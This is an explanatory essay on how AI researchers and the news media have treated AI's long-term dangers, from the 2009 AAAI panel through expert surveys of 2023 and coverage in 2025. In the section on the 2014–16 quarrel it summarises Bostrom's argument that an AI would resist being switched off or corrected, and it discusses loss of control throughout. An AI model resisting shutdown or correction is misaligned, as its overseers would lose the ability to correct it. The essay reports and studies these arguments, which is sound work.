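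Some researchers did discuss AI's long-term future. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, predicted during these years that robots would succeed humanity, and he welcomed the prospect. But most of those who warned of catastrophe worked outside university AI departments, and Russell told GiveWell that the subject had long belonged to science fiction and to a fringe that usually lacked strong technical credentials. A young researcher who took up the subject risked being seen as a dreamer.

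### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008, thirty-six years after Michie's meeting at Villa Serbelloni, the leaders of the field took up AI's long-term dangers again. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a study of the long-term future of AI and led it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, including whether machines would match or surpass human intelligence. According to the *Report from the Panel Chairs*, AAAI also asked it to separate myth from "potential realities" in people's anxieties, and to consider whether research needed guidelines or autonomous systems needed constraints.

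AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the two chairs. Nearly all were prominent computer scientists, and some, including Andrew Ng, Thomas Dietterich and Oren Etzioni, later argued publicly about AI risk. After several months of e-mails and telephone calls, 19 of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The chairs chose the place partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, which made it possible to move genes between organisms.

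In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman published the panel's interim findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. Its members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion, of a "coming singularity" (a name for the moment when machine progress escapes human understanding) and of any large-scale loss of control. They recommended telling the public that these outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and they wanted attention to return to problems that people could act on sooner. They still favoured research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could work out how likely one was.

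The panel was more worried about the near future. It discussed malicious software that might learn about its victims over a long period and then act in secret, and it recommended starting work on defences before criminals tried this. Another group within the panel considered who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake, such as in choosing a medical treatment or a target for a weapon. It also looked at how machines that appear to have feelings might affect the people who use them.

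Horvitz and Selman gave no count of opinions and did not explain the argument for thinking a loss of control unlikely. They came closest to giving a reason when they compared themselves with the biologists of 1975, who had faced sudden advances and recently stopped some of their experiments. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful" progress, and its researchers called the pace somewhat disappointing. The comparison supports the view that AI seemed too weak to be dangerous.

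The panel's recommendation to reassure the public is consistent with a wish to protect the field's image. The panel treated popular fear partly as a communication problem, and some members thought that non-experts had created the sense of urgency, for example with a book and a forthcoming film about the singularity. But the panel also published a discussion of intelligent malware and weapons that choose targets, which it probably would not have done if it had only wanted to protect the field's image.

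### Written answers from researchers

In 2011 and 2012 a blogger who wanted academics to take AI risk more seriously e-mailed a set of questions to AI researchers and published the replies. The replies don't come from a proper sample, because the blogger chose whom to ask and some never answered, including Minsky, who was the first to receive the questions. The wording also pointed respondents towards extinction, which many of them had probably given little thought. The answers are useful as examples of opinion because people signed them and gave their reasons.

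Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the field's founding researchers, took the questions most seriously. He thought there was an even chance that by 2050 machines would do about 80 per cent of human jobs at least as well as people, and a 90 per cent chance that such a machine could improve itself to a far higher level within five years. But he put the chance that badly made AI would wipe out humanity this century at 0.01 per cent, and he considered terrorists with nuclear weapons a greater risk. He wanted work on AI safety to begin at once, with slightly more money than it had, and to grow as human-level AI came closer.

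David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina said he had long wondered about such questions and was surprised that people were not more concerned. He was not worried himself, because the problems of AI still seemed so difficult. Peter Bentley of University College London thought the discussion a little silly. He saw danger only in AI so stupid that it killed people by accident, and he wished the field were on course to build something as clever as a frog. Hector Levesque, a Canadian specialist in how machines represent knowledge, rated the risk low and thought other threats, such as climate change, were much more likely to cause extinction.

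None of the four mentioned funding or the field's reputation, but this proves little because people seldom admit to such motives. Plaisted, however, found the question reasonable and put it off because the technology was so far behind, as one would expect if AI's weakness had kept researchers calm.

### The quarrel of 2014–16

The tone changed within a few years. Russell began speaking publicly about the risk in 2013, and in April 2014 he published an article on it with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made a detailed case for taking the risk seriously. In October Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". The World Science Festival later played recordings of famous warnings by Musk and Hawking. Musk guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and Hawking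 said that it could end the human race because people evolve too slowly to compete with a machine that redesigns itself.

Bostrom argued that a machine could be dangerous without becoming hostile. He held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily have the goals people have. Whatever its goal, it would also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it could not achieve the goal afterwards. Wiener had given a similar warning about machines that pursue goals too literally, and Bostrom added that the machine would have a motive to resist correction.

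Many AI researchers thought concern about long-term danger was premature. Ng, who had led deep learning projects at Google and then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in fifty years, people would not wait until the last year to start work, because they could not know how long a solution would take. He added that researchers were already putting enormous effort into making machines more capable, so he thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

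Dietterich and Horvitz took a middle position in a joint 2015 article. They judged the risk of losing control of AI to be very small and far in the future, but thought computer scientists should keep investigating it. They considered other problems more pressing, including software errors, cyberattacks, and systems that carry out an instruction literally when the user meant something else. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) also objected to some people's description of the danger as an explosion. He wrote that the metaphor suggested researchers were handling a substance like uranium, which would set off a chain reaction if they piled up enough of it in one place.

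When people from the different camps met, they disagreed less than the quotations suggest. *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015) describes a debate held by its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. The speakers included Russell, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep very capable AI safe, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, who had served on the AAAI panel. Their estimates of when superhuman machines might arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years, but they broadly agreed that AI would bring great benefits and that researchers should work on making machines behave as designed.

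Researchers in laboratories were less receptive. *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), a safety researcher's memoir, recalls colleagues dismissing Bostrom's book as "philosophy" and Russell as a specialist in methods that machine learning had overtaken. The three best-known pioneers of deep learning, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, all played the danger down, though Bengio soon conceded that it was probably good for a few people to think about it. By 2016 open mockery had mostly given way to polite indifference. *Diary of a Doomer* describes conferences where the researcher would tell strangers that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and they would answer that this was cool and describe their own work. Meanwhile, some researchers had begun to object that talk of extinction distracted people from present harms such as bias. Those who hold this view and those who worry about extinction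 still keep their distance from each other.

### Were researchers protecting the field?

Russell has given two rather different accounts of why his colleagues ignored the danger. In the 2014 conversation he listed several causes. The subject did not seem serious, and working on it took time from current projects. Researchers deeply invested in the benefits of AI sometimes heard talk of risk as an attack by people who feared technology. But according to GiveWell's notes, the key obstacle was that nobody had a technical framework for studying the problem, so a researcher who wanted to work on it would not have known where to start.

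By 2019 Russell had put the defensive motive first and was accusing his colleagues of "denial". His main example was a 2016 report in which a group of leading researchers wrote that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and were "probably" not possible. Russell thought this was the first time that serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible, and they had done so during a period of rapid progress. He suspected tribalism, an instinct to defend the group against a perceived attack. He also thought that predicting AI would never succeed was an odd way to defend it. The example is weaker than he suggests, because the sentence was about a race of robots like those in films and may not have been meant as a considered judgment about machine intelligence.

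Russell did not blame the AI winters in either account. He has discussed the 1980s collapse elsewhere, and The Decoder's *Warnings about runaway expectations are growing louder throughout the AI industry* quotes his explanation that the systems were not making money. The idea that the winters taught researchers to keep quiet therefore depends on a further assumption that they feared for their funding because they or their teachers had lost it before. This is plausible, since the speakers in 1984 were already discussing how to manage what sponsors believed. But they were worried about promising too much, and there is no known document from the winter years in which a researcher advises colleagues to hide a danger.

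Robert Atkinson, the president of ITIF, made the protective argument most plainly, though he did not build AI himself. At the 2015 debate he agreed that work on safety should begin, but warned that too much talk of doomsday could dry up research funds or provoke a backlash. Later that year ITIF published a report that called people who promoted such worries Luddites. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that Atkinson seemed to want researchers to hide risks to humanity rather than lose any money. They also pointed out that investment in AI had reached a record during the debate. The record investment shows that the fear was mistaken in 2015, though people could still have acted on it.

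The recollections of Selman, who had helped to lead the sceptical AAAI panel, support the rival explanation. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, he recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings, which came from outside the field, too alarmist. He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds for several reasons, mainly that machines were finally beginning to see and hear. Even the robot car that won the 2005 desert race had, in his words, driven around "blind". Once machines could perceive their surroundings, researchers could combine this ability with decades of work on planning and reasoning, and progress seemed to accelerate.

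In 1972, before either winter, McCarthy had also called AI too primitive to be dangerous. Researchers gave the same reason after the second winter, and one whose own funding was secure gave it in a private letter. They are therefore unlikely to have invented it to protect the field.

Weak technology cannot explain everything, however. Turing and Good took the danger seriously when computers could do almost nothing, because they were asking what would follow if the research succeeded. By 2015, Ng and Russell could see the same systems improving and still disagreed. *Diary of a Doomer* suggests that the deep learning pioneers, whose approach was finally working after years as the underdog, did not want to hear that success might be a disaster. That motive has little to do with fear of another winter. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell,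 2016) answered Etzioni, who had argued that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. This dispute over what experts believe suggests that some of them cared about how the field looked as well as about the machines.

The winters could also have reduced discussion of long-term danger without anyone hiding their views. After two disappointments, researchers had good grounds to expect slow progress, and a researcher who sincerely believes that human-level AI is a century away has little reason to study its dangers. Because big claims were held in contempt, few people then checked whether that belief was still true. This seems the most likely way the second winter discouraged discussion, and from outside it would look the same as deliberate silence.

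Private records could distinguish between these two explanations. If researchers were protecting the field, their letters and anonymous answers should show more worry than their public statements from the same years. If they simply thought AI too weak, their private and public statements should match, as McCarthy's do. The e-mails that the AAAI panel exchanged before Asilomar would be a good place to look.

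Comparisons between groups would also help. If the second winter made researchers reluctant to discuss long-term danger, those who lost grants in the late 1980s should have been quieter in 2010 than colleagues of the same age who had not. Discussion should also have been freer in countries where AI funding held up than in those where it collapsed. Nobody appears to have made either comparison. The timing of the recovery cannot settle the question, because money and better technology arrived together after 2012.

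Attitudes changed more slowly over the following years. Safety research gained workshops and a place at machine learning conferences, but in 2019 Russell still thought that the serious debate had not begun. *Diary of a Doomer*, whose author had hoped to persuade his colleagues by argument, credits the next big change to large language models, because colleagues could see the problems in systems they were using themselves. A new winter in which funding fell but the machines stayed as capable as they are now would be a sharper test, because weak technology could not be the reason if researchers then stopped talking about danger.

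## How has news coverage of AI's dangers changed?

Newspapers publish far more about AI's dangers than they did before ChatGPT, mainly because they publish far more about AI. Danger also makes up a somewhat larger share of that coverage, although positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones in the first half of 2023. Most of the dangers they report are present harms such as job loss and fraud. Fear of losing control of AI became more common in the New York Times between the 1980s and 2016, but it is unclear whether its share of coverage has grown since 2022.

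### "Electronic brains"

Newspapers wrote about thinking machines ten years before the Dartmouth workshop gave AI its name. In February 1946 the US Army unveiled ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic calculator in Philadelphia. In *ENIAC*, Martin (1995) examined 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles about the computer and later machines. Headlines called ENIAC a "magic brain", a "robot" and a "mechanical Einstein". The Los Alamos Times called it "a mathematical Frankenstein" in a sentence admiring its speed and accuracy. Most of the coverage was awestruck, with some fear mixed in.

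People who worked with early computers objected to comparing them to brains. When the London Times ran a story headed "An Electronic Brain" in November 1946, the physicist D. R. Hartree, who had tested ENIAC, wrote to the paper to criticise the term. A few days later, *An "Electronic Brain"* in the Press (1946), a New Zealand newspaper, reported a speech in which Admiral Mountbatten said the world faced a "revolution of the mind" and accused scientists of disclaiming responsibility for the results of their discoveries. A columnist in The Spectator (1949) was still reminding readers that a new calculator was not a mechanical brain, and The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) quoted mathematicians and computer scientists who worried about such machines.

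### Thirty years of the New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) provides the longest systematic record of AI in the news. Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz based their list of hopes and concerns partly on the work of the 2008–09 AAAI panel, which Horvitz had co-led. They collected every article the New York Times had published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million in all, and split them into paragraphs, which people can usually judge without reading the rest of the article. They kept only the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left more than 8,000.

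Fast and Horvitz then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, at 15 cents a paragraph. Three workers read each paragraph, rated how closely it related to AI and how optimistic it was, and marked whether it expressed particular hopes or concerns, such as loss of control, job losses, military uses or lack of progress. An article counted as raising a concern if at least one worker marked that concern in at least one paragraph. For each year, Fast and Horvitz divided the number of articles that raised a concern by the number of articles about AI, so a concern rises on this measure only if it spreads faster than AI coverage as a whole.

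Coverage of AI fell when the second winter began in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Over the whole period, the newspaper published two to three times as many optimistic articles about AI as pessimistic ones. The workers who rated the articles found this hard to judge, however, and only 70 per cent of them agreed on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic.

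The complaint that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, early in the second winter. Concern about losing control of AI was rarer then, but its share of AI articles had more than tripled by the 2010s. Worry about jobs also increased sharply, while predictions that AI would improve work became less common. Complaints about slow progress became slightly more common again, but many of these articles were about earlier failures.

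This method cannot cover the first AI winter, because Fast and Horvitz had only short abstracts for 1956 to 1986. Of these, 40 mentioned AI, the earliest from 1977. The first article they found expressing worry about AI taking jobs dates from the early 1980s, when the next boom was starting.

### How reliable is the rise in fear of losing control?

The workers marked only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, an average of fewer than eight a year. The early years must have had fewer than that, because the newspaper published much less about AI then. Fast and Horvitz give no count for the 1980s, but if it was ten, the underlying level could, by the usual statistical standard, be anywhere from about five to eighteen. A measured tripling could then reflect a true increase by a factor of as little as about 1.6 or as much as six.

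Some of the 231 mentions were also mistakes. To test the one-vote rule, Fast and Horvitz checked every paragraph that at least one worker had marked for military uses of AI, and found that 81 per cent expressed that concern. Requiring two votes removed all the errors but lost 41 per cent of the genuine cases. They checked only military uses, but if the same share of the loss-of-control mentions were correct, about 187 would be genuine and 44 would be errors.

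Those errors would not affect the trend if they made up the same share of mentions in every period. If workers mistakenly marked a fixed proportion of all AI articles, the errors would inflate the low early figures most, proportionally, and the true rise would be steeper than the measured one. The true rise could also be smaller, because the workers did this job soon after Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings and may have been quicker to see a loss of control in articles that named either man. The direction of the trend is probably right, but "more than triple" is too exact.

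A mention of a danger also doesn't mean that the journalist, or anyone quoted, thought it was real. One of Fast and Horvitz's examples is a 2009 article about computer scientists, "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI, who were debating whether to limit research. The scientists were evidently the AAAI panel, whose members were mostly sceptical about a loss of control.

Fast and Horvitz looked for the same trend on Reddit, a large discussion site. They used the labelled newspaper paragraphs to train a program to recognise text about loss of control, then ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The share of posts about loss of control also rose. In a check of 100 posts, the program's precision was 0.8, meaning that 80% of the posts it flagged were about loss of control. The rise on Reddit makes it less likely that the recent rise in the newspaper was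 a quirk of its editors. But the program was trained on the same workers' labels, so it could repeat their mistakes. The posts also cannot confirm the comparison with the 1980s, because they date only from 2010.

Fast and Horvitz used newspaper coverage as a stand-in for public opinion, and the title of their paper includes the words "public perception". But coverage measures attention rather than opinion. An editor may print more about a danger because a famous person has mentioned it, while readers remain as worried as before. The tone of the press can also differ from that of social media, though people who post about AI are not a cross-section of the public either. A Latin American index from 2023 rated 42 per cent of digital news coverage of AI as optimistic and 13 per cent as pessimistic, but on social media pessimism led optimism by 31 per cent to 23 per cent.

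### Volume and tone after ChatGPT

Two studies compare the six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the six months after it. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian). The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little more than sixfold, although the paper's summary gives the rise as tenfold. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the growth.

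The other study, Sanguinetti and Palomo's *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), used a media database instead and found a similar figure. It covered one national and one regional newspaper from each of five countries: Britain, Spain, France, Germany and the United States. These papers ran 273 headlines about AI in the six months before the release and 1,409 in the six months after, about five times as many. The number was still rising when the study ended in May 2023.

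The tone of coverage changed less than its volume. Ryazanov's group used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes. It would label a sentence with the verb "warn", for example, as describing a warning. The researchers picked out the labels connected with danger, such as risk, weapons and theft. The share of articles with at least one of these labels rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Because the sites were also publishing more about AI overall, the number of these articles rose from about 50 a month to about 380. If the share had stayed at 37.7 per cent, the number would still have risen to nearly 320.

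A sentence about AI can contain a danger word without describing harm from AI, since AI can also detect fraud or disease. Two of the researchers therefore read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third before the release to about two thirds afterwards. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share that described a vague threat, without explaining what AI might do, also roughly doubled, to nearly 30 per cent.

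Sanguinetti and Palomo found that the share of negative headlines rose by 59 per cent and the share of positive ones fell by 26 per cent, though positive headlines remained more common. Earlier coverage had also leaned positive. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found coverage of AI largely positive and concerned with business. According to *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), an earlier analysis found the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo growing more critical before ChatGPT. The excitement about ChatGPT was also tempered by criticism in some places. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of leading American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023 that found more tension and uncertainty about AI's future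 than the usual complaints about hype would suggest.

Sanguinetti and Palomo also built an index of "AI anxiety" in headlines. It rose by 11 per cent overall, falling by 7 per cent in national newspapers but rising by 61 per cent in regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that regional papers had less expertise to draw on when they suddenly had to cover AI. But the index measures style as much as fear, because it combines nine features of a headline, including question marks, the future tense and verbs that make AI sound human.

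The regional figure also partly reflects a change in the sample. La Voz de Galicia, the calmest of the ten papers, supplied 79 of the roughly 100 regional headlines before the release but only about a third afterwards. The average would have risen even if no paper had changed its style. In the three regional papers whose coverage grew most, the index rose by 16 to 50 per cent.

### Which dangers make the news

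In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted the dangers reported in English-language news from 27 countries by type. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to summarise every harm from AI reported in 42,853 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. It found at least one harm in 16,312 articles. About half of these (50.6 per cent) reported societal risks, chiefly economic harm and political deception. A third covered legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations and discrimination. Existential risks, which here included loss of control and AI that acts against human interests, appeared in 7.2 per cent, or about 1,200 articles, which is just under 3 per cent of the full sample. Environmental damage was the least common of the six categories, at 1.9 per cent.

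These shares are approximate. The researchers labelled 1,060 harms by hand and compared the model's labels with their own. Agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they judged about 15 per cent of the model's labels plainly wrong. They reported only the six categories in which the model had found at least 70 per cent of the cases they had marked by hand. They had to leave out most articles behind paywalls, so the sample is weak evidence about newspapers that charge their readers.

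Existential risk appeared in 9 per cent of the European and Middle Eastern articles and was least common in Africa, where societal risks were most prominent. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, used a different list of risks, on which the model's labels matched the researchers' much more often (0.90). For each of three risks on that list, the table gives the percentage of harm-reporting articles in each country that mentioned it. An article could mention more than one.

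| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 |

This list has no separate entry for extinction, which falls in the same category as ordinary failures such as unreliable software. That category appeared in 20 per cent of the American articles. In the examples Allaham and colleagues read from it, left-leaning American outlets wrote about systems that were too weak or easy to break, while right-leaning outlets wrote about systems that might destroy humanity. The 27-country study found a similar but modest difference, with existential risk appearing in 9.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and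 6.8 per cent from left-leaning ones.

The two sides also meant different things by "misuse". Some right-leaning outlets feared the government would use AI to promote left-wing views, while some left-leaning ones feared AI would spread far-right propaganda. So an article about AI's dangers may mostly be about an older political quarrel.

Both studies by Allaham's group pool nearly three years of news, so they don't show whether existential risk became more prominent after ChatGPT's release. The best evidence on that comes from Ryazanov and colleagues, who counted articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI). The number rose from 15 before the release to 100 after it, but their share of all AI articles stayed at about 1.9 per cent.

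Mentions of AGI are a poor measure of existential fears, since an article can discuss AGI without mentioning danger or warn of extinction without using the term. The count also ended too early, on 31 May 2023. In June, TIME magazine put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. The share may have jumped that summer, when prominent researchers' warnings were in the news, and fallen back later. Nobody appears to have tracked it through those months with a single method.

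### Whose voices are in the news

After ChatGPT's release, leaders appeared more often in sentences about AI. Ryazanov and colleagues found that words for leaders, such as "CEO" or "president", rose from 0.6 to 1.1 per cent of all labels. Words for making a statement rose from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent, partly because journalists were quoting more experts and officials, and partly because they had begun to quote chatbots. The researchers think this worsened the existing problem of companies having more say than academics, activists or the public. They cite an older study of the American and British press, in which the ten most-cited AI scholars received 70 per cent of the space given to such experts.

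Ordinary people were largely missing from the coverage before ChatGPT as well, according to earlier research summarised in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*. When company heads and ministers become the main speakers, the dangers they discuss are likely to get more space, whether or not others share their concern.

Freethink's opinion piece makes a related complaint about the coverage of extinction. It argues that two communities shaped the debate about AI risk and that journalists should tell readers so. These are effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the rationality community, which grew up around websites about clear thinking. The studies of news coverage did not count how often members of either group appeared, so they cannot confirm or refute their influence on the debate.

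### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

The only count that runs to the end of 2025 comes from a study of share prices. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles for those containing both a term for AI and a word for risk, such as "danger", "fear" or "crisis". These made up 0.31 per cent of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.70 per cent in 2025, a roughly 25-fold increase, with the steepest climb after 2022. Attention to AI in connection with risk therefore did not fade after ChatGPT's novelty wore off.

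Much of this increase may have little to do with fear of AI. An article about a chip maker's share price can mention AI in one paragraph and the risk of a recession in another, and the search would count it. Shen used software to sort the 7,787 matching articles into 18 topics, then read the 20 most typical articles in each. A topic counted as relevant if at least five of the 20 discussed harm from AI, and four topics did not meet that threshold. A business newspaper also has more reason to mention AI when companies are spending heavily on it. Without a count of all the newspaper's AI articles, nobody can tell whether a growing share of them discussed risk.

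Shen's results also show that automatic labels can be misleading. The software produced a series for news about misinformation, but Shen found that most of the articles behind its peaks were about regulation, including the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. The software found no topic that matched failures of AI safety, although one article in the collection had the headline "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". A program that sorts thousands of articles into 18 groups tends to merge rare subjects into larger ones.

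The pace of AI development has also become a topic in its own right. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They also interviewed AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They identified three main debates: how to build AI, whether to see it as a tool or as something with a mind, and how people should use it, especially whether to slow its development down or speed it up. People may want to slow down because they fear job losses or because they fear extinction, so this last debate doesn't show which danger they had in mind.

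*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a "dramatic resurgence" that year of claims that AI could cause human extinction, and objects that they distract from the power AI companies are already gathering. It cites two widely discussed publications as evidence but does not count news articles. Shen's count includes 2025 but does not separate extinction from other risks, and no comparable count for 2026 appears to exist yet.

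## What do AI researchers think of the risks, and has that changed since ChatGPT?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys expect AI to do more good than harm, but more than half also see at least a 5 per cent chance that it will lead to human extinction or something about as bad. The median estimate was 5 per cent in 2016, in summer 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and in October 2023. After the release, researchers expected human-level machines much sooner, but they did not rate a catastrophe as more likely. About 3 per cent name existential risk as their greatest worry, far fewer than name misuse or misinformation.

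### Surveys before the boom

The next known survey after Michie's 1972 poll took place in 2006, at a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop. Of the 123 people who voted, 41 per cent thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Another 41 per cent thought doing so would take more than 50 years.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) published those votes in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, along with a survey of their own. They contacted 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 answers (31 per cent). They asked respondents to assume that a machine would one day be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, respondents gave the worst outcome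 18 per cent.

The four groups in the survey gave widely different estimates. People from two Oxford conferences on AGI put the chance of the worst outcome at 24 per cent, and people from a conference on the philosophy of AI put it at 18 per cent. The figure was 8 per cent among the hundred most-cited AI researchers and 6 per cent among members of the Greek AI association. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, whose participants supplied about two thirds of the answers. In the AGI group, 65 per cent of those asked replied, compared with 10 per cent in the Greek association. The most-cited researchers are probably a better guide to opinion in the field, but only 29 of them answered.

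Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, distrusted these results and organised his own poll in March 2016. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent a single question to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for a long record of important work, and 80 (41 per cent) replied. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years and 25 per cent never.

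Etzioni took this as evidence that few experts considered AI a threat. Dafoe and Russell objected that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. They added that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Etzioni replied that he had offered unique data and that their remaining differences would be settled in time. His critics were right on the main point, since a person can expect superintelligence to be fifty years away and still think it dangerous.

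The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the best series for judging change because its questions have stayed almost the same. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has led it since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Dafoe was one of her collaborators on the first round. They wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, rather than relying on people who attend events about AGI. The blog Slate Star Codex reports that 352 of 1,634 replied, or 22 per cent.

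The survey used a similar five-part question about long-run effects. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a 2016 median probability of 5 per cent for extremely bad outcomes "(e.g. human extinction)" and 20 per cent for extremely good ones. The next round ran from June to August 2022, ending about four months before ChatGPT's release. It drew 738 responses, from 17 per cent of those invited, and the median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5 per cent.

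Other surveys from these years gave different figures. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues put much the same question to authors from the same two conferences, and 524 of 2,652 took part. The median probability they gave for extremely bad outcomes was 2 per cent. This lower figure seems more likely to reflect ordinary variation between surveys of similar people than a dip and recovery in opinion between 2016 and 2022. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. About 5 per cent of the target group, or 327 people, took part, and 36 per cent of them agreed.

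### The October 2023 survey

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues expanded the survey to six publication venues and looked for the email address of everyone who had published there in the previous year. Their emails reached about 18,500 researchers, and 2,778 (15 per cent) responded. The team offered $50 for completing the survey, which took about 16 minutes, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to take part.

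To find out how much wording mattered, they randomly gave each participant one of three questions about extinction:

- How likely is it that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? The median of 1,321 answers was 5 per cent, and 47 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent.
- What is the chance that human inability to control advanced AI will cause the same outcome? The median of 661 answers was 10 per cent, and 51 per cent gave at least 10 per cent.
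- What is the chance that AI advances will cause it within the next 100 years? The median of 655 answers was 5 per cent, and 41 per cent gave at least 10 per cent.

These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, and extinction from that one cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size should have given consistent medians. Wording alone can therefore double the headline figure. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

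Researchers also disagree more than the median suggests. The mean answer to the general question was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Nearly everyone also answered the older five-part question, and 68 per cent of them thought good outcomes more likely than bad, but most researchers were unsure. Almost half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, and more than half of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

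Their opinions on policy were just as mixed. About 70 per cent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful for humanity, 35 per cent chose slower progress and 39 per cent chose faster. A majority (55 per cent) thought people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

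The biggest change from 2022 was in the predicted dates. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year by which researchers saw an even chance of this moved from 2060 to 2047, after changing by only one year between 2016 and 2022. For a similar question about machines taking over every occupation, the year moved from 2164 to 2116.

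The direction of this shift is more reliable than the dates. A machine that can do every task should also be able to do nearly every job, yet the two forecasts are about 70 years apart. Respondents who named the year when they thought human-level machines would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Both figures are shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so respondents did come to expect these machines sooner.

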